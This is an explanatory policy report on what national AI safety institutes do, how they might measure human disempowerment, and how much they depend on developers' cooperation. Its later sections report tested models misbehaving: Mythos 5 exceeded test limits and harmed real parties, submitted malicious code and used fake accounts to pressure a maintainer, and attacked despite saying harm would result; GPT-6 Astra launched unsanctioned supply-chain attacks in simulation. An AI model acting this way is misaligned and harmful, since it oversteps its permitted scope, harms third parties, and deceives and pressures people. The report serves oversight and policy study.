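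Even proof that AI had caused the decline in labor's share wouldn't show that people had lost influence. Profits also go to people, as Davidson pointed out, although to fewer of them. Labor's share was only 50.6% in 1935, when Congress gave most private-sector workers a legal right to unionize and bargain. Employers still needed those workers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove that need. To test their claim, researchers would need to know whether strikes still stop production, how much tax revenue comes from wages, and whether laws change when most voters want them to. An AI safety institute has no special ability to answer those questions.

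### No agreed threshold

The labor share has just fallen below 50% on one official measure, but crossing that line means very little. A second official measure, which covers businesses and counts some of what the self-employed earn, was still above half in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026). Nothing in theory or history suggests that workers lose their influence at 50%. Kulveit and colleagues left the question of thresholds open.

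One answer is to track the evidence without setting a threshold. Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) grades 12 economic indicators by how strongly they point to an AI "takeoff". As of May, seven showed no evidence, three mild evidence and two strong evidence. The lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) replaces "takeoff" with "transformation". Readers who dislike either word can still use the grades, which is an advantage over a single alarm level.

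Moon and Boudreaux want policymakers to consider minimum levels of human participation in areas such as democratic government and critical infrastructure. They also want organizations to check whether they could restore human decision-making. This check could produce a threshold with practical meaning. Suppose a ministry's AI system handles 20,000 benefit claims a week, and the remaining staff can handle 2,000 without it. If hiring and training replacements takes ten weeks, switching the system off would create a backlog of 180,000 claims. If claimants can't go more than four weeks without money, the ministry can no longer, in practice, switch the system off, even if it has the legal authority to do so.

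*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost both their influence and any realistic way to get it back. The second loss is the most important part of the theory, and a yearly drill would give some warning of it, at least for one service at a time.

### Slow change and fast releases

Social statistics move slowly, and published figures can be revised. In September 2026 the Bureau of Economic Analysis lowered its estimate of labor's share for 2024 from 51.9% to 51.4%. That revision was as large as the whole decline from 2024 to 2025. An institute that issued a warning after one bad year might have to withdraw it after the next revision.

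AI models change much faster, and one software update could take a department from reviewing every case to reviewing none. The best remedy is to collect monthly figures from the department's logs and require it to report any change in who reviews which cases. The figures remain comparable when the department buys a different model.

The planted-error test needs more care, because better models make subtler mistakes. If officials reject fewer planted errors in 2028 than in 2026, they may have become careless, or the errors may be harder to spot. Testers could distinguish these explanations by including some errors as obvious as those in the first test. They would have to invent new cases each time, since officials might recognize the old ones.

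### When is delegation a loss?

When a ministry uses AI to decide claims in a day instead of three months, its officials lose discretion. An indicator that counted only officials' decisions would record this as a loss of human influence. But applicants who get correct decisions sooner and can still appeal to a person may have more control over their lives than before.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks at how people use chatbots, makes the same point about individuals. Deferring to AI isn't harmful in itself, but it becomes a problem when, for example, it distorts people's view of reality or leads them to value judgments that aren't really their own. The reverse mistake is to count power that people can't use. The forum post on measuring disempowerment describes a hypothetical AI that hands you a remote control for the universe without telling you what the buttons do. In theory you have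 enormous power, but you can't use it to get anything you want.

These judgments get harder when an institute combines many indicators. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes human agency on a scale from 0 to 1, and acknowledges that any rating depends on which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count. Suppose the rating for courts falls from 0.9 to 0.6 while the rating for access to benefits rises from 0.5 to 0.8. With equal weights, the average stays at 0.7. If courts count double, the average falls from 0.77 to 0.67. An institute can't determine by measurement which weights to use, and an unelected technical body shouldn't choose them for the country.

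An institute can avoid much of this trouble by reporting who gained influence and who lost it. For the benefits ministry, it could publish both the share of decisions that officials review and the share of refusals that claimants persuade a person to reconsider. Ministers and voters could then argue about whether the gains justified the losses. Choosing what to publish would still involve values, but readers could see the choice and object to it.

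### Central banks and climate bodies

Defenders of monitoring can point out that public bodies already track contested quantities. Inflation has several official measures, which often differ. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports that prices rose at an annual rate of 2.1%, 2.5% or 2.7%, depending on which goods and services the index covered. The Federal Reserve's 2% target is a policy choice rather than a scientific finding. Likewise, scientists measure global temperature, but governments chose the Paris Agreement's goal of trying to limit warming to 1.5°C.

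An institute could measure how long a ministry would need to work without its AI system, and Parliament could decide how long is too long. This division of work is a good reply to the complaint about thresholds. Central banks offer a fair reply to the demand for proof of cause before any monitoring starts, since they track prices every month while economists argue about why prices are rising.

The comparison is weaker on what the numbers mean, because human influence has no common unit. An index of it would be much easier to dispute than a temperature reading or even a price index, where people disagree about the weights but each price is a definite sum of money. Central banks can also change interest rates when inflation is too high, whereas an AI safety institute could only tell someone else that people were losing control. The comparison therefore supports tracking particular quantities,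 such as the share of decisions made without review, but gives little support to an official score for human influence as a whole.

### Which indicators suit an institute

The planted-error test is the best fit. It uses what testers already know about how models fail, and it produces a demonstration that others can repeat. Testing chatbots' support for users' agency is also easy to add, because *HumanAgencyBench* uses language models to simulate users and mark the answers. But that makes it a test of models, so it can't show whether real people are losing influence. An institute should also publish the benchmark's six results separately, because an average can hide a model's weaknesses. In the original study, Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding manipulation of users' values.

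An institute is also well suited to measuring handoff at AI companies, because few other public bodies have working relations with developers or could judge the evidence. The companies would have to agree to share that evidence.

An institute would need a partner for the remaining measures of government, because departments hold the logs and run the services. The institute could write the definitions and check a sample while an audit office collected the figures. UK AISI could propose this, but it has no stated right to demand the records. For machine-written media, UK AISI could test detectors for Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, which already surveys how people get their news.

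An institute should leave the labor share to statistical agencies and central banks, which already publish and study it. It should leave any overall index of human influence to academics and independent projects. A public website, *Tracking AI Influence*, already aims to collect indicators for the economy, culture and government, and the people who run it can choose how to weight them without appearing to speak for the state.

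Moon and Boudreaux suggest that NIST, the US standards agency, could treat the make-up of decisive coalitions as one dimension of AI risk. Testing whether officials in one federal agency catch deliberately planted errors would better fit the focus of NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation on "demonstrable risks", because the result could be observed directly.

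## What the institutes of Canada, Japan, South Korea and Singapore are asked to do

None of the institutes in Canada, Japan, South Korea and Singapore appears to publish regular measurements of AI's effects on its country, including effects on human influence. Their mandates don't prevent this work, since all four include wording that a willing director could use to justify it. Public money in Canada and Singapore has funded projects on how AI misleads or mistreats particular groups of people, but these are one-off studies and exercises, so they can't show whether a problem is growing.

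| Country | Host of the institute | Wording that reaches beyond the model | Closest work on society |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canada | Industry department | "Societal" challenges; fraud; systems that hinder human oversight | Research grants on fake content in courts and on dialect bias |
| Singapore | Nanyang Technological University | Social norms; governance and policy | Tests of models across languages and cultures |
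| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Disinformation; risks to users over a system's whole life | Guidance for companies that check their own products |
| South Korea | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Trust in a society that uses AI | A list of risks that need national management |

### Canada's grants

Canada's institute, CAISI (also the US center's initials in 2025), mostly funds outside researchers. The government launched it in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, or C$10 million a year, which is less than a tenth of UK AISI's budget. The institute has no regulatory authority, according to Research Money.

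Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the AI minister, describes a policy office inside the industry department and two streams of research. In one, researchers propose projects and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) funds them. In the other, the government chooses projects and the National Research Council, its research organization, carries them out. Academica Group's *Canada launches AI-focused institute* reports that CIFAR's stream receives C$27 million, so more than half of the original funding goes to projects that researchers propose.

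The briefing refers broadly to "societal, technical, and ethical challenges". The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's website is more specific, naming impersonation, fraud, and the development or deployment of systems that may "hinder human oversight". Someone worried about gradual disempowerment could cite that last phrase. If a benefits office approves AI recommendations faster than its officials can read them, the deployment hinders oversight even though the model isn't resisting it. None of the projects in the briefing covers this kind of case.

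CIFAR's program announced ten small grants in June 2025, on subjects including misinformation and the safety of AI in real-world use. In November it added two larger research networks, one of which aims to make models safer and fairer for linguistic minorities by reducing bias against their dialects. UK AISI had given up work on bias nine months earlier, so Canada's institute has the wider remit on this subject.

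The other network studies AI-generated content in the justice system. It is the clearest case of the institute funding research on a public institution rather than a model. Fake recordings could mislead a court, and once everyone knows how easy they are to make, a guilty defendant can claim that a genuine recording is fake.

A research network can develop ways to handle both problems, but only the courts could show whether the problems were getting worse. Suppose lawyers challenge 50 recordings as AI fakes in 2026, and judges agree with 25 of the challenges. Two years later, lawyers challenge 150 and judges agree with 30. If the judges are right, the number of detected fakes has barely changed, but the number of genuine recordings challenged has risen from 25 to 120. Courts would have to record every challenge and its outcome for years after the grant ended to detect such a change.

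The 13 projects at the National Research Council are closer to engineering. They include deepfake detection, safe robots, the risks of autonomous agents, and new benchmarks.

McLauchlan (2026) reported in *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* that Canada's new AI strategy, published in June, pledged C$50 million to the institute. If that comes on top of the 2024 sum, it doubles the institute's funding. CFJC Today said the money is for monitoring emerging risks and advancing research. Supporters of a wider role would welcome the word "monitoring", but "emerging risks" could as easily mean the next model's hacking ability as AI's effects on society.

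### Tests across languages in Singapore

In 2024 Singapore designated an existing research center, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, as its AI safety institute. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us* page, the institute's purpose is to drive the country's AI evaluation and testing. It works with the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates media and telecommunications and promotes the digital economy. The Digital Trust Centre's *About us* page lists governance and policy among its initial interests, along with testing, safe design and "content assurance".

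The center's director, Lam Kwok Yan, has since argued in an article by IMDA (2026) that AI safety is no longer purely technical, because a model also has to fit the social norms of the place where people use it. In practice, Singapore has mainly tested models on a wider range of languages and cultures, though Lam's view seems to call for studying society as well.

The largest exercise took place in November and December 2024, when IMDA and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence asked people from across Asia to provoke models into harmful or biased answers. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Singapore Launches New AI Safety Initiatives at Global AI Action Summit* describes it as the first multicultural and multilingual exercise of its kind. Resaro, an AI testing company, reports about 350 participants from nine countries. Gender bias was the most prominent problem the participants found, followed by bias about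 race, religion and geography, among other things.

These results show that the models had biases that an English-language test could miss. They don't show how often an ordinary user in Hanoi or Jakarta encounters one, because the participants were trying to make the models fail. Gender bias may have ranked first partly because participants looked for it most. Measuring what users experience would require a sample of ordinary conversations and a way to find out whether the biased answers changed what anyone did.

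Singapore and Britain also led a joint test by several institutes of how models perform in different languages. Canada contributed Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu. People who knew the languages caught mistakes in the automatic scoring. Testing in several languages matters because an average can hide a serious weakness in one of them. Suppose a model refuses 98% of harmful requests in English and 80% in Telugu, and 95% of the test is in English. The overall refusal rate is 97.1%, even though a harmful request in Telugu succeeds ten times as often as one in English. The government of a country with many Telugu speakers would want to know that, but it would still need a survey to learn how many of them use the model.

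IMDA's recent work has moved further toward testing products. According to GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms*, a government testing program that began in February 2025 has covered 30 AI applications from 14 sectors. With about two applications per sector, the program can learn how to test a hospital's chatbot, but it has too few to draw any conclusions about AI in hospitals. Singapore now plans to certify private companies to do this testing, much as Cavanaugh and Camilleri want Britain to do.

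### Japan's twelve ministries

Japan's institute is better placed than the others to get official data. Twelve ministries and agencies and five related organizations take part in it (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2026). Its secretariat is in the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which answers to the economy ministry and the Digital Agency. UK AISI would have to approach each department separately for records of how officials use AI, whereas Japan's institute already meets with many of the ministries concerned. However, taking part doesn't necessarily oblige a ministry to share anything.

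So far the institute has used this position mainly to develop standards and guidance. The Japan AI Safety Institute (2025) lists among its tasks research on safety standards, checking tools, disinformation countermeasures and cybersecurity, as well as evaluation methods and international cooperation. A year later the institute described its aims as helping developers and users recognize AI's risks, and reducing those risks throughout a system's life. Because these aims include users and cover a system's whole life, they would allow the institute to study what happens after release.

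The institute's guide to evaluating AI safety, first published in September 2024, lists ten aspects of a system for companies to consider, including toxic output, misinformation and manipulation, fairness, privacy and high-risk uses. It covers many more harms than the US center's "demonstrable" risks. If many companies follow the guide, Japanese products may well improve, but the government won't automatically learn what the companies' checks found. Japan would learn how common manipulation is only if the companies tested for it in the same way and somebody collected the results.

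The institute had about 30 staff in late 2025, when a draft of the government's first basic plan for AI called for "immediately" doubling that number, as The Legal Wire reported. Under the draft, the institute would develop a system for evaluating AI's safety, so most of the new staff were probably meant for testing.

JD Supra's *Post Election Japan* describes plans elsewhere in the Japanese government to offer Gennai, its generative AI platform, to more than 100,000 officials from around May 2026. This gives Japan's institute a rare chance to measure whether officials still check the AI's output. The institute could run a planted-error test on Gennai every year in a few of its member ministries. The best time for a first measurement was before the rollout, but the institute's 2025 task list included no such test.

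### South Korea's AI Basic Act

Of the four countries, South Korea has given its institute the strongest legal basis. The institute opened in November 2024 in the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a state-funded engineering laboratory. A month later the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, which names the institute. The act consolidated 19 bills and took effect in January 2026, according to the OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The institute would therefore be harder to close than those in Britain and the United States, which their governments could close by their own decision.

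As the assembly passed it, Article 12 gives the institute two purposes, to protect people's lives, bodies and property from the risks of AI and to maintain the basis for trust in a society that uses it. The second could support a great deal of social research, but the tasks that follow are mostly technical, such as analyzing risks and studying evaluation methods and standards. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* summarizes them as research on safety risks and cooperation.

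The Korea AI Safety Institute has read its purpose narrowly. Its *AI Safety Assessment* says the institute will identify risks that need management at the national level, such as models that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons and models that could get around human oversight. British and American testers look for the same kinds of danger.

Other articles of the act deal with effects on society. The contents list published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute has separate articles on impact assessments of "high-impact" AI (Article 35), on surveys, statistics and indicators (Article 38), and on investigations (Article 40). CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, includes the assessment of school students among high-impact uses. Companies assess the impact of their own systems, while the science ministry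 is responsible for surveys and investigations.

This is close to the view that departments with data and legal powers should study society while institutes test models. But the Ministry of Science and ICT (2024) also presented the act as a way to support the AI industry through research, training data and data centers. The ministry may therefore be more interested in counting companies that adopt AI than in finding people AI has harmed.

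ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) proposed that the assembly amend Article 12 so that the institute could test systems already in use in high-impact sectors, monitor failures and incidents, and publish its findings. ITIF evidently didn't think the act as passed gave the institute that job. ITIF is a Washington think tank that usually opposes heavy regulation of technology, and it wanted the change in order to replace rules based on how much computing power a model used in training, which it considers a poor guide to risk.

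The proposal would produce a regular national measurement, which none of the four institutes now has, but incident counts need careful interpretation. If reported incidents rose from 100 to 200 in a year while the use of AI tripled, the rate per use would fall by a third, even though the number of people harmed might have doubled. An institute would have to publish both the count and the rate, so it would also need to measure use. A decline in human influence might never appear in the counts, because nobody files an incident report when an official gradually stops checking an AI system's advice.

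The institute's first director, Kim Myung-joo, said at its opening that it was not a regulator, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*. It could monitor failures without becoming one, but companies might be more guarded with an institute that published their mistakes.

### The network drops "safety"

All four institutes belong to an international network that the United States launched in San Francisco in November 2024. Its other members are Australia, Britain, the European Union, France, Kenya and the United States. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as technical organizations that help "governments and society understand the risks" of advanced AI. The members planned to cooperate on research, testing, guidance and including countries at all levels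 of development.

The network did begin with one subject that extends well beyond the model, which was synthetic content (text, images, sound and video that AI generates). At the launch, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced more than $11 million for research on it. Canada and Australia led this work and published a research agenda in July 2025. Synthetic content can harm people who never use AI, such as voters who see a faked speech, and the harm depends on how much of the content circulates.

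In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain took over as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Narayan, the British AI minister, said trust was a necessity, and the announcement linked trust to the adoption of AI and to new jobs. Another likely reason for the new name is that the United States had dropped "safety" from its own institute's name six months earlier, which would have made the network's old name awkward. The institutes of Canada, Japan, South Korea and Singapore all kept "safety" in their names.

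### What the network agreed in 2026

The network's two 2026 reports are about how to test models well. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February, lists eight points on which members agreed. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, and state how uncertain the results are. They should also consider different languages and cultures, the point that most clearly reflects Singapore's work. Anyone who uses a test to support a claim about real-world effects should explain their reasoning openly.

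That last requirement is the closest the eight points come to addressing AI's effects on society. It would be a useful check on anyone who tried to turn a persuasion score into a forecast about an election, but the members could meet it without measuring those effects.

The members left five questions open. They agreed that evaluators should test whole AI systems, including the tools and instructions around a model, but not on how to do it. They also hadn't settled whether evaluators need a "risk model", a theory of how the thing they measure could lead to harm. Without such a theory, nobody can choose what to measure when studying society-wide effects. For example, a fall in the share of benefit decisions reviewed by humans is worrying only if someone can explain how it leads to harm. The network didn't list how to track AI's effects on a whole population among its open questions.

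The members met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026). It covers tests that a computer can score and is written for outside companies and organizations that test AI. Among other things, it recommends that evaluators use 70% to 80% of a test's questions to adjust their prompts and settings and keep the rest for the final score, so that they don't tune a model to the questions used to grade it.

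The guidance leaves out tests of agents, tests of how a model tends to behave, and human uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI. Uplift studies are about the simplest human studies, since they need only volunteers, a task and a comparison group. The network says it may cover these three subjects later. The guidance also leaves out the interpretation of results.

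The document gives a good reason not to stop there. It warns that evaluators who decide to automate a test tend to drift toward what a machine can easily score and away from what they wanted to know. The same could happen to the network, which started with the tests that were easiest to standardize. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network's next guidance will pay particular attention to agents.

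Neither of the two reports mentions synthetic content, which was backed with $11 million at the launch. The work may be continuing, and Canada's institute still links to the 2025 research agenda, but the network no longer presents the subject as a priority.

These documents do not discuss society, but that is weaker evidence about the members themselves. There is no reason for a guide to scoring tests to discuss the labor market, and Britain coordinates the network while running its own monitoring team. Ten governments with different politics will also agree more easily on how to calculate a standard error than on which social changes are harmful.

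Two governments may find it easier to agree. On October 13, 2026, Canada and Britain renewed a 2024 partnership between their institutes. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026) lists "furthering societal resilience" among the partnership's aims, and "societal resilience" is what UK AISI calls its monitoring work. An earlier C$1 million agreement between the institutes funded research on AI alignment.

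The October statement then names standards, information sharing and technical cooperation as its three areas for action. Societal resilience isn't one of them, though the governments do promise to share lessons on "building domestic resilience". The statement doesn't mention a joint survey, but one would be an inexpensive way to make that promise more concrete. If each institute asked 2,000 adults the same question every year, such as whether they had followed an AI system's advice on money or health without checking it, the institutes could reliably detect a difference of four or five percentage points between countries or from one year to the next.

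## Whether an institute that needs developers' cooperation can publish unwelcome findings

UK AISI can survey the public without any company's permission, but it can test an unreleased model only if the developer provides it. A developer that disliked one of the institute's reports could withhold its next model. This gives the institute a reason to soften its criticism of the companies, and it would have the same reason if it used their data to monitor society. It has still published findings that must have been unwelcome to OpenAI and Anthropic, and at least OpenAI kept cooperating afterwards. The US center has stopped publishing, and the pressure on it reportedly came from the White House.

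### The bargain

The institute sees a model early, often in a version with weaker safeguards. The developer gets free testing by people who may know things its own staff aren't cleared to know, with results in time to fix problems. It can also tell customers and legislators that a government has examined the model. But either side can end the arrangement, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that Britain would need new legislation to change that.

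The US center works in much the same way. In May 2026, when it was still called CAISI, it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, these cover tests before release, assessments afterwards and other research, and allow testing in classified settings. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models, and developers frequently gave it versions with reduced or no safeguards. A spokesperson said in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) that the center's older partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI continued under updated terms.

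UK AISI signed a new research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and one with Microsoft in May 2026. AISI says the Microsoft agreement covers tests of high-risk capabilities, tests of safeguards, and research on societal resilience, so a large AI company is already its partner in studying AI's effects on society. A February 2026 partnership with ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, also covers societal implications.

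Neither NIST's announcement nor AISI's brief summaries of its own agreements mention whether a developer may read, correct, delay or block a report before publication. It does no harm for a company to read a draft and correct a mistake or ask testers to remove a detail that would help a hacker. A right to delay is more serious. If a company could hold back a report for 90 days and replaced its models every four months, the report would be current for only about a month after publication. If a company could refuse publication altogether, readers would see only the reports it approved. The June 2026 House bill would go some way toward giving companies that power, since it would bar the center from publishing a company's information without consent.

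### The interruption of September 2026

*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reported on September 9 that Anthropic had not given UK AISI its new model. It was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release testing.

The reason became clearer two weeks later. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) relays Politico's September 24 report that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until the US government had tested them. A senior official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and that the policy applied to every new frontier model "because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

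The Telegraph reported on October 11 that the administration had reversed its decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the break at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. For Anthropic's models, it lasted at least 32 days, counting from Kelly's article.

At the current pace, developers can release several models in a month. Kelly notes that on September 22 alone, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. UK AISI may have been unable to test these three models and Mythos 5.1 before release. It could still test the September 22 models as an ordinary customer, but it would then see only what the public sees.

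The White House's explanation of the episode fits the facts better than the suspicion that Anthropic was punishing UK AISI. The suspicion comes from the timing. On August 4, the institute disclosed that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had acted against real people during a test, and five weeks later it was without the next Mythos model. But OpenAI received the same request, and Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to American organizations. The administration had also been restricting releases for months. In June it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners, the first such request before a launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). According to Stan, Bloomberg also reported that the government had earlier blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

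If that reading is right, a more tactful institute would have lost access too, which weakens the argument for tact. Softening reports may please a developer, but it doesn't protect an institute from a decision that Washington makes for other reasons.

### White House influence over the US center

The US center's problem is different because it has access to models but no longer tells the public what it finds. In June, Hsiao (2026) wrote in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* that the administration had told the center to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. Congress started asking about the lack of reports in August, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story that ABC News published in November.

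The center's name did appear on a new assessment in July, which UK AISI published on its own website. The two bodies had jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading American models at cyberattacks. This is one report, and the order may never have covered Chinese models, but the White House also had no reason to dislike the result.

Two former officials, speaking anonymously to protect people who still work at the center, told the Associated Press that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs its science office, and Sean Cairncross,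 the national cyber director. Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had reportedly invited the two men to help manage the center about six months before that.

Cairncross's office is the one that asked developers to keep their models from the British testers. It also handles the White House's framework for testing advanced models, which was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for information about the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government. The office then declined to hand over key documents anyway, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Given that record, the office seems unlikely to insist that the center publish more.

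The center is also badly placed to resist pressure. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in since.

There is a case for the new arrangement. A White House official told The Information that the center and the White House had trouble coordinating through the Commerce Department. Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. It could use both, since the story puts its annual budget at $10 million, about an eighth of UK AISI's. Secrecy can also make sense when a report describes how to attack something.

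Critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. None of these reports describes an altered finding, and the industry is divided. OpenAI, one of the companies being tested, had asked policymakers to give the center more money and support, while the government that ran the center was keeping the test results from the public.

UK AISI could come under similar pressure, since it now shares a department with the AI Taskforce. Ministers don't seem to have silenced it so far. Its directors sent Burnham a very gloomy letter in November, and the letter became public within days.

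### What UK AISI has published

The institute's record of publishing unwelcome findings about named models is better than its dependence on developers would suggest. Its August disclosure concerned Mythos 5, whose task was to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended limits in ways that affected real people or organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The disclosure was embarrassing for the institute as well, because its staff had deliberately left internet access on, as was then standard in its cyber tests.

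On September 28, while the White House's request still stood, the institute published an unfavorable result about OpenAI. Staff had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release to see whether it would launch attacks that nobody had asked for. They used another AI model to simulate Astra's environment, so nothing Astra did reached the outside world, and they switched off the filters that normally block such behavior. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra launched these attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

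The institute returned to Mythos 5 on October 23. AISI (2026) describes the most severe case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the scenario in simulation. Mythos 5 often concluded, through poor reasoning, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5.

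OpenAI's behavior is the clearest evidence that UK AISI didn't lose developers' cooperation by publishing unwelcome findings. By December 1, about two months after its report on GPT-6 Astra, the institute had tested the newer GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards off, which takes the developer's help. A setup error gave the model a head start in this test, called Zero Energy, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Anthropic also cooperated. It published its own analysis of the Mythos 5 incident on the same day as the institute's October report, so the two must have agreed on at least the date.

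This is encouraging, but the record covers only two companies and a few months. The findings were also ones that developers can tolerate. A company wants to know if its model attacks strangers, because it can then retrain the model and might otherwise learn about the problem from a victim. Some results even work as advertising. A report that a model defeated the hardest available network is a warning to governments, but it also shows customers that the model is extremely capable.

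Findings about society could be harder for a company to accept. Suppose UK AISI found that people who spent hours a day with one company's chatbot became lonelier. The company's only fix might be to get its customers to use the product less. A finding that its business customers had stopped hiring beginners would be just as awkward, since the company may be selling its product as a replacement for some of that labor. The institute hasn't yet published anything so damaging to a named company's business, so its record doesn't show what would happen if it did.

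### Findings that nobody sees

The published record is also hard to judge because it doesn't show whether findings were withheld. Suppose an institute tests 20 models in a year and finds serious faults in ten. If it publishes all 20 reports, readers learn that half the models were faulty. If companies persuade it to withhold five of the reports that found faults, readers see 15 reports, five of which describe faults, and conclude that a third of the models were faulty.

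Staff can also censor themselves, which leaves no suppressed report to leak. They might skip a test that could cause trouble, or write "some concerning behavior" instead of giving a number. Several unfavorable reports show that an institute can publish bad news, but its staff may still have avoided or softened other findings.

Medicine has a partial remedy for withheld results. Leading medical journals require researchers to register a clinical trial before it starts, so that others can notice if the results never appear. An AI safety institute could keep a similar register. Each entry would list a test's number, date and general subject, and the institute would add the model's name once the developer had released the model. If a result was too dangerous to publish, the institute could record that and give the reason. Outsiders could then count the missing reports. The register wouldn't reveal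 tests that staff decided not to run, and developers might object that it would disclose how many unreleased models they have. Delaying each entry until the model's release would mostly address that objection.

### Which data require a company's permission

An institute that monitored AI's effects on society would depend on developers for some of its data, but not most. The table groups the main sources by whose agreement the institute would need.

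| Source | What it could show | Who has to agree | What could happen after an unwelcome finding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developers' usage logs | What people use AI for, how often and for how long | The developer | The developer stops sharing |
| Unreleased models, or models without safeguards | How persuasive the next model will be | The developer | The developer withholds the next model |
| Experiments with public models | Changes in volunteers' opinions or habits | The volunteers, within the company's terms of use | The company tightens its terms |
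| Chat histories that users donate | Real use, by those who donate | The users | Little, while users can get copies of their own data |
| Surveys | Use and reliance, as people describe them | The people surveyed | Little |
| Public software listings | Tools available to AI agents | Usually nobody | The website restricts automated searches |
| Official statistics | Jobs, pay and companies' use of AI | Statistical offices, for unpublished records | Ministers cut the budget for the figures |
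| Government computer logs | Which decisions officials still review | The department concerned | The department stops cooperating |

UK AISI needed no special permission from developers for most of its published work on society, including its persuasion experiments, its survey on AI companionship and its count of agent tools. But even the public listings it used for that count aren't wholly independent of the industry, since many came from GitHub, which Microsoft owns.

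Usage logs are still worth having, because most surveys include too few people to measure rare behavior. Suppose one in a thousand users of a chatbot talks to it about their feelings for more than three hours a day. A survey of 2,000 users would find about two such people. A company with ten million British users could find 10,000 of them in its logs, and see whether the number had doubled in a year.

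But if an institute based its main measure on those logs, the company could end the series at any time, and would have the strongest reason to do so when the numbers looked worst. It would be safer to ask the same questions in a yearly survey too, so that the institute would still have a rougher measure if the company withdrew. Donated chat histories would help check what people say in surveys, though they have their own bias, since the heaviest or most embarrassed users may be the least willing to share.

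A company can also retaliate indirectly. It can't stop UK AISI from surveying teenagers about its chatbot, but it can delay giving the institute its next model to test. This threat exists only because the institute both tests models and studies society. A statistical office doesn't need access to companies' models, which is a good argument for having it run the most commercially sensitive surveys.

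### Would legal powers help?

The obvious remedy is to make access compulsory, as the Ada Lovelace Institute has proposed. An institute with a legal right to test models could publish an unfavorable report without worrying that the developer would withhold its next model. Even the Trump administration, which has repeatedly dismissed calls for binding safety rules, has moved a little in this direction. Its AI task force said on October 9 that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

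But a British law probably would not have prevented the September dispute. Britain can set conditions for products sold there, but Mythos 5.1 was available only to American organizations. If Parliament had demanded the model while the White House was asking Anthropic to withhold it, the company would almost certainly have obeyed its own government.

The argument against compelling companies to cooperate is that they now give more than a law would probably require. They provide early versions of their models, remove safeguards and help testers when something breaks. If a bad result could lead to a fine or a ban, their lawyers would probably tell them to provide only what the law required, as late as it allowed.

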